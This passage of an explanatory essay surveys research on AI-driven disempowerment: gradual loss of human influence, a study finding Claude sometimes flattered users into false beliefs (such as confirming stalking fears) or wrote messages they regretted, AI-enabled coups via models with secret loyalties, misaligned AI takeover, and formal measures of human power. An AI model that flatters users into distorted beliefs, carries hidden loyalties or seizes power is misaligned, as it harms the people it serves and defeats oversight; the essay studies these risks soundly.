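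Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects much more resistance than these accounts allow for. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but omit feedback that could slow it. New technology has often provoked organised opposition. The Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Jedlička also doubts that people everywhere would lose power in the same way, because he expects the European Union, China and the United States, with their different institutions, to respond differently.

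His term *social singularity* refers to a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. But if enough people believed that AI was going to disempower them, they might make that belief false by stopping or redirecting AI development.

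Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* gives little attention to resistance. It discusses regulation, protest and revolution mainly to explain why they might fail. But his examples also fit its argument. He notes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking revolts was often short-lived, and the writers had leverage because studios still needed them. Resistance would have the best chance early on, while employers and governments still need the protesters. Jedlička doesn't predict that it would succeed, and he accepts that suppressing an uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades.

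### From less influence to none

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, gradual changes in institutions could make people's loss of influence permanent without a catastrophe along the way. Kulveit and colleagues write that recovery might become impossible because people would have no labour to withhold, might not understand the systems they wanted to change, and could face automated policing that predicted and stopped protests.

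These reasons show that recovery would be hard, but not that the loss would be permanent. If every AI system still follows instructions, the people who give the instructions could in principle change course. The loss would be permanent only if nobody controlled enough of the system to redirect it, or if those who did preferred things as they were. The first would require much deeper confusion than exists in today's institutions. In the second case, a few people would rule everyone else. Some of the AI systems might also stop following instructions, but then the disempowerment would no longer be purely gradual.

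Opinions differ widely on how likely this outcome is. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. He expected the extinction to result from pollution, resource depletion or war caused by industries that could sustain themselves without people. This is one researcher's judgement, and no past automation comes close to testing it.

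The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different gradual danger, which she calls *accumulative* risk. As Jedlička summarises her scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?*, several less severe harms build up together:

- AI assistants manipulate people.
- Digital attacks and biological threats become more common, and people find it harder to know what is true.
- Surveillance spreads and trust declines.
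- The economy becomes unstable.
- People lose rights.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, each harm leaves society less able to cope with the others, until an event that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. A rising number of AI-related crises would be a warning sign. In Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, institutions might go on working smoothly while serving people less and less, and this could happen during a long period of peace and economic growth.

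Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting such a change by tracking how much of GDP goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular content people still create and how complex new laws have become. None of these figures measures influence directly, since a company could let AI make thousands of decisions and still be able to overrule them all. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within military AI. Without one, people might give up authority through a series of small changes before anyone noticed.

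### Disempowerment in a single conversation

The effect of AI on individuals is easier to study, because people already ask chatbots what to believe and what to do. The largest such study, *Who's in Charge?*, examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of its four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, are affiliated with Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas of the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, had earlier helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argued that AI could disempower people.

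In the study's terms, people can be *situationally disempowered* in three ways, each of which is a matter of degree:

1. They may have a false picture of the world.
2. They may make inauthentic value judgements, which don't reflect what they themselves care about.
3. They may act against their own values.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives examples of how Claude could disempower someone who is deciding whether to leave her job. Claude might give her a false idea of how well she would suit other jobs. It might lead her to care more about salary or job titles when she really values creative work. Or it might write a cover letter that doesn't express her real motives, and she then sends it unchanged.

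Losing a skill doesn't necessarily count as disempowerment. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where he wants to go. Following someone else's advice doesn't necessarily count either, since children defer to their parents and patients to their doctors.

Researchers usually can't tell from a conversation what a user's values are or what she did afterwards. The study therefore mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly disempower the user. It separately recorded signs that this had happened, such as a user writing that she regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

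### How often it happened

Sharma and his colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations, which protected users' privacy.

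| Kind of potential | Severe cases | Conversations with signs of an actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Distorted actions | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. At the same rates, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

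About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. The potential was also higher when users were in a crisis, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. In about 1 conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability.

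Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought than by inventing facts, which was rare. In some severe cases, it confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. In conversations about values, it sometimes called a user's partner toxic and told the user to leave. It most often distorted actions by writing complete messages for users to send to romantic interests or relatives. Some users sent these messages and immediately regretted it, and the study's summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me".

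Anthropic stresses that users generally asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to the answers. "Manipulation" is therefore a poor description of most cases. But Claude's part still wasn't harmless, since it could have questioned a conspiracy theory or asked a user what she wanted to say in her own words.

The rates are less precise than they look. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale it could do that and still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. Small errors matter a great deal when cases are this rare. At a rate of 0.076 per cent, or 76 conversations in 100,000, wrongly rating 50 harmless conversations as severe would mean that only about 26 of the 76 were real. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations in tests, and users who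 regret Claude's advice may never return to say so.

### Changes over time and what users prefer

To look for trends, the study used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it.

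A shift towards personal topics doesn't explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within the topics with the highest risk. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. People may also have submitted fewer complaints about simple mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample. The data can't show which explanation is right or whether the trend extends to conversations nobody rated.

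Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. But ratings stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false and acted on it, as one would expect if they hadn't noticed that the belief was false.

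These ratings could create a bad incentive, because developers often train assistants to give answers that people like, using a *preference model* that predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and his colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model chose the best. Letting it choose from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so it didn't have the strong bias that the user ratings would suggest, but it also did little to discourage such answers. The model that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

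### What the conversations cannot show

The study covers one company's assistant during a short period. Anthropic reports that its newer models tend to flatter users less, so the rates may have changed since. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone who asks Claude about her marriage every evening gradually loses confidence in her own judgement. It also can't show whether she would have made worse decisions after talking to a friend, because it had no comparison group.

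The study's definition of disempowerment excludes some kinds of dependence. In a LessWrong discussion of *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, one commenter asked how to classify good advice that slowly weakens people's habit of deciding for themselves. If the advice is accurate and suits the person's values, it wouldn't count as disempowering under that definition. Yet this may be the most common way for a helpful assistant to make people dependent. Researchers could investigate it by testing assistants' behaviour directly. *Who's in Charge?* mentions HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues built in 2025 to measure how often assistants support human agency. Such a test could compare assistants, but researchers would still have to follow users over time to find out how the assistants affect them.

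The connection between individual and gradual disempowerment is also still speculative. Sharma and his colleagues suggest that people will compete with human–AI teams before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams do more work but their output doesn't reflect the values of the people in them, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values while people are still doing it. The study's data offer little evidence of this so far. Software development was the most common topic and had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential, while the highest rates were in conversations about people's private lives.

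## How AI could concentrate power in a few people's hands

Much of AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what the people in charge of them want. If it succeeds, a great deal will depend on who those people are. A president or company head could use a large, obedient AI workforce to disempower nearly everyone else.

### What counts as extreme concentration

Power is already very unequal. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in the equivalent of only about 0.6 per cent of it. Hadshar is concerned with a much more extreme concentration of power, in which a small number of people could make all the important decisions about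 the future without effective oversight.

Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration differently. In their definition, AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order reinforces itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Hadshar also thinks that extreme concentration would probably be hard to reverse, but she treats this as a further claim and doesn't make it part of the definition. Some invented cases show the difference:

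| Situation | Extreme for 80,000 Hours? | Extreme for Stead and Hobbs? |
|---|---|---|
| A small group makes every important decision worldwide but loses power after ten years | Yes | No |
| The leaders of one alliance permanently rule five billion people, while other countries govern themselves | No | Yes |
| A coup gives one person permanent control of a medium-sized country | No | No |

Neither definition specifies how many people count as "a few". A single dictator clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a thousand owners of AI companies would.

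Other definitions of power concentration are much milder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unfair distribution and more inequality. It quotes a comment that centralisation is already happening. Support for that claim isn't evidence that a handful of people will rule the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why people can't correct it.

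### Why seizing power has needed other people

Large projects have always needed many workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince their workers that the project is good, or at least acceptable. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that replacing human workers with AI could remove this check on people who want to seize power.

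Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to cooperate, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that they all cooperate is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If AI systems that always obey replace 18 of the commanders, only two people can still refuse, and the chance rises to 0.9² = 0.81.

Coups don't always need many participants. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small groups can succeed if other forces stay out of the way, perhaps because they fear bloodshed or think the plotters have already won. These cases suggest that a coup's success depends mostly on whether others resist. AI could also weaken that check by replacing soldiers who might have stepped in.

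AI systems wouldn't necessarily obey, however. If the 18 systems all ran on the same model, and its developers had trained it to refuse unlawful orders, all 18 would probably refuse. That could make a coup harder than it is today. But anyone who managed to change the model would get all 18 to obey at once, whereas a plotter has to persuade human commanders separately.

### Three risk factors

*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three main risk factors: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

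A government might openly train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law, and defend this as an ordinary chain of command. Armed forces will hopefully be cautious about autonomous weapons, but Hadshar warns that competition between great powers could lead them to rush. She cites forecasters on the website Metaculus, who gave a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal AI weapon by 2030.

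An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to behave as intended but serves somebody else, like a spy. Company insiders or a foreign government might instill this loyalty. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to models that governments later use. Researchers have already trained models to have hidden objectives, though these were basic and easy to detect. Auditors could look for secret loyalties by testing models in many situations, studying how they work internally and searching their training data. The auditors might still fail if a company gave them too little access or had far more sophisticated AI than they did.

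Companies already use some AI models that they haven't released. Withholding a dangerous model from the public can prevent misuse, but it may also give a few executives or officials far better tools than everyone who is supposed to hold them accountable. If AI systems automated AI research, one developer's lead could grow quickly, perhaps into what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

### Safeguards, and who controls them

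Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile lists several safeguards that apply to companies and governments:

- Developers can train AI systems to follow the law and not to help anyone seize power, and let others test whether they comply.
- Auditors can check models for secret loyalties, and better security can stop insiders from tampering with them.
- Laws can require companies to disclose what their AI can do and how they use it, and can protect whistleblowers.
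- Legislatures and auditors can get access to the best AI systems, even when it isn't safe to release them to everyone.

These measures help against different risk factors. An audit could expose a secret loyalty, but it wouldn't help against a president whom the law allows to command every military AI system. Giving the legislature powerful AI might help in that case, if legislators are willing to oppose the president.

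Some safeguards also shift power from one group to another. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that government supervision of AI companies could make it harder for a company to stage a coup but easier for officials to abuse their position. Even a secret loyalty could have a good purpose, such as letting a company disable its systems if a government tried to use them to seize power. Audits would remove that option, but relying on it would be dangerous because outsiders couldn't know whether a company would use it only against tyrants.

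People in power may also remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Requiring several people to approve any change to a model's training therefore protects against a coup only if those people are independent and can say no without losing their jobs.

### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could also become concentrated through wealth, or through damage to people's ability to understand what is happening. She expects these to combine with deliberate power grabs. Wealth buys political influence, for example, and confused citizens are less likely to notice or resist a coup.

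About half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If one company replaced some of that labour and collected a tenth of that money, its revenue would be $5 trillion, more than seven times Walmart's. The company would have enormous influence, but its revenue would still be less than 5 per cent of world GDP, which is about $110 trillion.

A country or company could concentrate power much further by *outgrowing the world*, or becoming richer than everyone else combined and then widening its lead. If a country started with half of world output and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, it would have 99 per cent of output after about 20 years. Meanwhile, it would have to keep its technology from spreading, give up some gains from trade and avoid splitting apart. Hadshar considers this possible but quite speculative. Reaching half of world output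 would also be hard, since no country has more than a quarter.

Elections might not prevent this concentration of power. Hadshar described to Qureshi an America where small groups in each party choose the candidates, helped by AI systems that favour the companies that built them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering larger payments from the state. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment.

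Hadshar thinks the most likely future includes people who deliberately seek this kind of power. She said that if AI stopped improving at its December 2025 level, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about extreme concentration.

### How coups, takeovers and gradual disempowerment overlap

A coup with AI and a takeover by AI could look much the same from outside, since in both cases AI systems overpower a country's institutions. They differ in whether the AI systems seize power for themselves or for the people who control them. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar sorts such scenarios by who ends up with power and whether anyone sought it. The main scenarios fit her grid roughly like this:

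| | Humans end up with power | AI systems end up with power |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone seeks power** | A small group uses AI to stage a coup | Misaligned AI systems take over |
| **Concentration emerges without a plan** | A few owners grow rich as most people lose their economic value | Institutions gradually come to rely on AI and stop responding to people |

Hadshar sees both distinctions as matters of degree. A company head might automate his staff's jobs to cut costs and only later notice how much power this has given him. A president might stage a coup on the advice of AI systems and then leave most decisions to them.

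She finds the contrast between sudden and gradual change less helpful. Politicians might spend ten years dismantling a democracy, which would be gradual but deliberate. Or competing companies might release extremely persuasive AI before people had any defence against it. Within months, most people could lose the ability to judge what was true, even though nobody had planned it.

One commenter objected that every system that survives has to seek power, so what Hadshar calls "emergent" is just power-seeking over a longer period. Hadshar admitted the term was vague but said she was asking whether it makes sense to imagine someone consciously trying to concentrate power. The question matters because a conspirator will try to get around a safeguard, while companies caught in harmful competition might welcome a rule that binds them all.

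Hadshar doesn't usually think about AI risk in this way, partly because she prefers finer categories. She also points out that an AI takeover or gradual disempowerment might not concentrate power. Thousands of AI systems could share it, with no humans among the powerful, which she calls a *power shift*. There might then be no ruler for people to overthrow or bargain with.

The grid also helps show why making AI obedient has mixed effects. An AI system that reliably follows instructions is less likely to take over for itself but more useful to someone planning a coup. A would-be dictator now has to worry that AI might turn on him, and better alignment would remove that worry. If he attempted a coup with unreliable AI, he could accidentally cause an AI takeover, because he would have put AI systems in charge of the armed forces and pushed aside the people who might have stopped them.

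Training AI to obey the law and not just its user would reduce both dangers, but developers would have to decide what an AI should do when a government changes the law to keep itself in power.

### Whether such power would last

Dictatorships have ended because their leaders died, rivals defeated or outcompeted them, or too many people stopped cooperating. Hadshar argues that AI could make each of these less likely to end a dictatorship. AI systems could keep enforcing a dead leader's wishes, and strikes would achieve little if the economy didn't need workers. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Even if several powers remained, they might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement to leave one another alone, though it isn't clear that this is technically possible.

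These arguments apply most strongly to a single world government with an almost fully automated economy. A dictator who controlled one country would still face competition from others, and one who depended on imported chips could lose access to them.

Life under a few rulers might also be comfortable. In a discussion of *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, one commenter argued that AI could create so much wealth that a few mildly generous rich people could look after everyone. If the world economy were 100 times its present size, 1 per cent of it would be about $110 trillion a year, or almost $14,000 for each of eight billion people. Another commenter replied that not every powerful person would be generous, and that most poor people might end up controlled by those who weren't.

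Even generous rulers could stop paying people at any time, so by the republican standard that Oberman borrows from Pettit, those people would be rich but unfree. Hadshar adds that rulers who never had to listen to anyone might make their moral mistakes permanent, as the Victorians or the Romans might have done if nobody had been able to replace them.

### Whether AI favours concentration at all

80,000 Hours acknowledges that power might stay distributed. AI could be less transformative than Hadshar expects, or automating AI research might speed up progress only a little, so that no developer gets far ahead. Governments could tax the gains and spread them more widely. Most powerful people today would lose out if a small group took control, so they have good reason to prevent it. But they might fail if AI advanced faster than they could react or if the group hid what it was doing.

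In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technologist and investor, argues that advanced AI is not a natural monopoly. People stay with an operating system partly because their programs and colleagues depend on it, but they can easily switch between language models. If a company raised its prices or biased its model's answers, customers could leave. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would further limit the company's power.

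Open models still need computers to run on, and control of computers is much more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of AI computing capacity. No company controls the entire supply chain, so these firms can check one another to some extent. But a government with authority over several of them might be able to cut off a rival.

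Competition also doesn't protect everyone equally. Five AI companies might charge low prices and keep one another from becoming too powerful while their customers used AI to replace most workers. The owners of many firms would then gain power, and people who live on wages would lose it. Likewise, rival states could prevent a world dictatorship even if each became a dictatorship.

### Restricting AI or spreading it

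The best-known safeguards against an AI takeover and against human concentration of power can conflict. If governments allowed only a few supervised developers to build the most capable AI, those developers would face less pressure to neglect safety, and criminals would have fewer chances to misuse the technology. But the developers, or the officials supervising them, would have an advantage over everyone else. Wide access would reduce that advantage but also make dangerous systems harder to control.

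The following invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose one carefully supervised project has a 3 per cent chance of causing an AI takeover and a 15 per cent chance of leading to a human dictatorship. With five projects, the chance of a dictatorship falls to 3 per cent, but competition makes each project less careful, so each independently has a 4 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. The chance that at least one of them does so is

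1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18

| | One project | Five projects, if every loss of control leads to a takeover | Five projects, if other AI systems stop half of the takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 3% | 18% | 9% |
| Human dictatorship | 15% | 3% | 3% |
| Either, assuming both can't happen | 18% | 21% | 12% |

The order depends on whether AI systems can protect people from other AI systems. Naam expects that they can, and wants developers to use each other's AI to check their own. He also argues that defenders need wide access to AI to secure their own systems, although he expects cyberattacks to get worse in the near term. Carlsmith's warning about global vulnerability is a reason not to rely too heavily on such protection, since the systems people turn to for help might have the same faults as the one that went wrong.

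Naam considers concentration of power the greatest risk and compares attempts to control AI to a papal order of 1501 that demanded control over printing presses. But a printing press can't act on its own, so the comparison holds only if people keep control of AI. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. Much of his disagreement with people who favour restricting AI is therefore about how likely a takeover is.

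In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Davidson and Hadshar found it very unclear whether a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would be good or bad. They guessed that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

### The debate among AI companies

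Company leaders now discuss the same choice. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive told his staff in October 2026 that the AI race could end in three ways. First, an international agency, modelled on the one that monitors nuclear energy, could audit the most powerful systems and control the world's use of computing power. Second, the leading companies could merge into one organisation, which would end the race between them. Third, one company could build AI that improves itself and become powerful enough to cut its rivals off from chips, an outcome Altman called terrible. He reportedly favoured the agency, though OpenAI plans to take up to a year to decide which path to support.

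Clubic's *« Il ne veut pas me laisser trop de pouvoir »* describes an interview in which Altman said that competition is much better for the world. He also suggested that many founders of AI companies trust only themselves to build such powerful technology. If he is right, fear of concentrated power has intensified the race, because each founder responded to the danger by starting another company.

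OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. In principle, the body could keep several developers in competition while holding them all to the same safety rules. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies are going ahead without government oversight. Meta and Nvidia oppose the plan, arguing that it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors. Both have their own commercial interests, since Meta develops competing models and Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry.

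The newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) similarly criticizes the voluntary safety agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. If Congress later made it law, the signatories would already have the staff and procedures to comply, while smaller firms would have to pay for new ones. For now, the agreement imposes little on anyone. David Robinson, who recently left a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, calls it "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to* (2026). Binding rules could answer his objection, but lawmakers would have to keep compliance affordable for smaller developers.

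### Proposals that try to do both

Some measures reduce both dangers. An audit for hidden objectives can reveal them whether a person planted them or they arose by accident in training. Giving independent auditors and legislators access to a dangerous model limits its owner's advantage without releasing the model to criminals.

Other proposals would allow a central project but limit its power. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls such a project the most desirable feasible option, while listing concentration of power among its main risks. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what to do if the first project to develop AGI might become something like a world government. It recommends that a coalition of democratic countries run the project, with fixed voting shares and a time limit on the arrangement. Countries outside the coalition would receive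 major benefits and credible assurances that the project won't later violate their sovereignty.

If several governments created a joint AI project, voting shares could stop any one member from giving orders alone. A time limit on the project would be harder to guarantee, because the project might be more powerful than those governments by the time the limit expired. The governments could reduce this problem by allowing the project only to train the basic models and leaving competing companies to turn them into products. The project would then have less money and political influence, but it would still control the models that those companies all depended on.

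*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes keeping public, private and open-source developers in competition and giving independent oversight bodies the power to require developers to provide evidence. It also recommends that permission for AI systems to make decisions expire after a set time, and that there be public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens don't depend entirely on companies. Public infrastructure would give people an alternative if companies abused their position, but it could also increase the power of any sitting government that controlled it.

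## How human power can be measured

Warnings about disempowerment would be easier to check if researchers could quantify a person's power. POWER, the measure used in the theorems about optimal agents, assumes perfect choices, which people don't make. Researchers have developed two main ways to measure one person's "power to". One is based on how much the person's actions could change what happens, and the other on how reliably the person could attain a range of goals.

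### Empowerment as channel capacity

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for one quantity that almost any creature would benefit from increasing. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, and money gives a person more options. In the board game Othello, players with more available moves do better on average. But counting available actions isn't enough, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results.

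They therefore treated the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives one when it later perceives the result. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information about the action that the result could carry:

E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

- A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent perceives afterwards.
- H(S) is the uncertainty about S in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.
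- H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains for someone who knows the action.
- "max" means the highest value that any way of choosing among the actions could produce.

If nothing is random, H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results. Eight buttons that open eight different doors give 3 bits. If the eight buttons open only four doors, two buttons to each door, empowerment falls to 2 bits. Randomness also lowers empowerment. Suppose a lamp has an "on" and an "off" button, but each does the opposite one time in ten. Pressing both equally often makes H(S) equal to 1 bit, while H(S | A) is about 0.47 bits, so empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

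Klyubin and his colleagues count a result toward an agent's empowerment only if the agent perceives it. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive it, this adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could observe it. An animal that can produce a flash of light and see it gains empowerment even if the flash is useless. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a more general definition, in which a "sensor" picks out the parts of the future that the agent wants to control. A person's empowerment could therefore differ a great deal depending on whether the researcher includes her health or only her bank balance.

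### Two approximations

Empowerment is hard to compute because the number of action sequences grows quickly with their length. Someone with four possible moves at each step has more than a million sequences of ten moves.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) wanted an approximation fast enough to train an AI assistant while real people used it. In *AvE*, they simulate random sequences of actions from the person's current position and measure the variance of the final states (how spread out they are).

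They first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. Some assistants tried to infer the goal from the person's movements, while others tried to increase the person's empowerment. These are the results over 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre:

| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
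|---|---|---|
| Inferring the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferring the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferring the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increasing empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Increasing the variance of final states | 100% | 6.71 |

An assistant that inferred the wrong goal sometimes put a block on the right one. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment avoided this but took longer, because it wasn't clearing a path to a particular place. In a user study, people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an assistant that could change their inputs. Rewarding the assistant for increasing the variance taught it to steady the craft, and people landed successfully more often.

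The variance of final positions can be a poor substitute for empowerment, though. Someone who can reach position 0 or 10 on a line has 1 bit of empowerment, while someone who can reach 0, 1, 2 or 3 has 2 bits. But if each position is equally likely, the variance is 25 for the first person and 1.25 for the second. Random gusts of wind would also increase the variance without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes noise is low and the same everywhere.

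Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure what they call *effective empowerment*, the information that a person's current action carries about later states, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. They estimate it with a neural network that learns which actions tend to come before which states. Their assistant did better than earlier methods on harder versions of the grid test, and the method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

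They also proved that, over a long enough period, increasing effective empowerment guarantees the person at least a certain average reward. But the proof assumes that the person's possible goals cover all states of the world evenly, so it doesn't cover situations where most of what a person can control is useless to her.

An estimate based on people's actual behaviour is easier to make, but it measures the power they use rather than the power they have. If a woman always orders coffee, her order carries no information because it is completely predictable. Her effective empowerment in the café is therefore zero, even though she could order tea.

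### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead. A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what she wants. For each possible goal g, they ask how likely she would be to attain it if she pursued it. Her capability C in state s is

- 1 if the goal already holds in s;
- 0 if events have ended without the goal being attained;
- γ times the expected value of C in the next state otherwise.

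As before, γ is the discount factor, so C is the probability of reaching the goal, multiplied by γ for each step it takes. If γ is 0.9 and the person has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the goal in exactly two steps, C is 0.9² × 0.8 ≈ 0.65.

The probabilities depend on a model of how people behave. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, people act partly from habit. Otherwise they tend to choose actions that look better to them, but they make mistakes and may be wrong about what others will do. If someone could claim a benefit only by filling in a form she has never heard of, that benefit would therefore add little to her power.

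Her overall power is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum covers all the possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. If she can attain k goals for certain, I is log₂ k. In the earlier example of a person and an AI agent who can each attain eight goals, both start with 3 bits. When the person can attain sixteen and the agent a thousand, they have 4 bits and about 10 bits.

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms, which are conditions that they think any good measure should meet:

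| Condition | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| C depends only on the probabilities of what happens. It is 0 for goals the person can't reach and 1 only for goals already attained. | Capabilities have a common scale, so one can compare them between people. |
| Before a goal is attained, C depends only on the possible values of C at the next step. | One can calculate C by working backwards from the future. |
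| The names of goals don't matter, more capability always means more power, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which gives more power. Unreachable goals add nothing. | One can calculate power by applying the same function to each C and adding the results. |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. | Reliable goals count more than in proportion to their probability. |
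| Delaying all goals equally doesn't change which situation gives more power. | The function is C^ζ, with ζ above 1. |
| Power in unconnected parts of life adds up. | The formula has a logarithm. |

The axioms don't fully determine the discount factor or ζ. Heitzig and Potham chose the simple discount factor because it was the easiest form that met their conditions, and they used separate arguments to set ζ at 2.

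With ζ = 2, a goal that the person can attain half the time contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum. If she has a 50 per cent chance of attaining each of two goals, the sum is 0.5. Changing the chances to 90 and 10 per cent raises it to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so her power increases. This makes sense if people can plan better around things they can rely on. But she would be worse off if the goal she actually had was the one whose chance fell to 10 per cent.

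### Certain outcomes and coin tosses

Suppose a traveller can choose between a ticket to Lisbon and a ticket to Oslo. Another traveller has to choose between two mystery tickets. With one, a coin toss decides between Lisbon and Oslo, and with the other, it decides between Rome and Cairo. If each destination is a possible goal and we ignore discounting, the two measures compare as follows:

| Situation | Empowerment | Goal attainment (I with ζ = 2) |
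|---|---|---|
| A choice between two certain outcomes | 1 bit | log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit |
| A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes | 1 bit | log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits |
| No choice, and four equally likely outcomes | 0 bits | log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits |
| No choice, and one certain outcome | 0 bits | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

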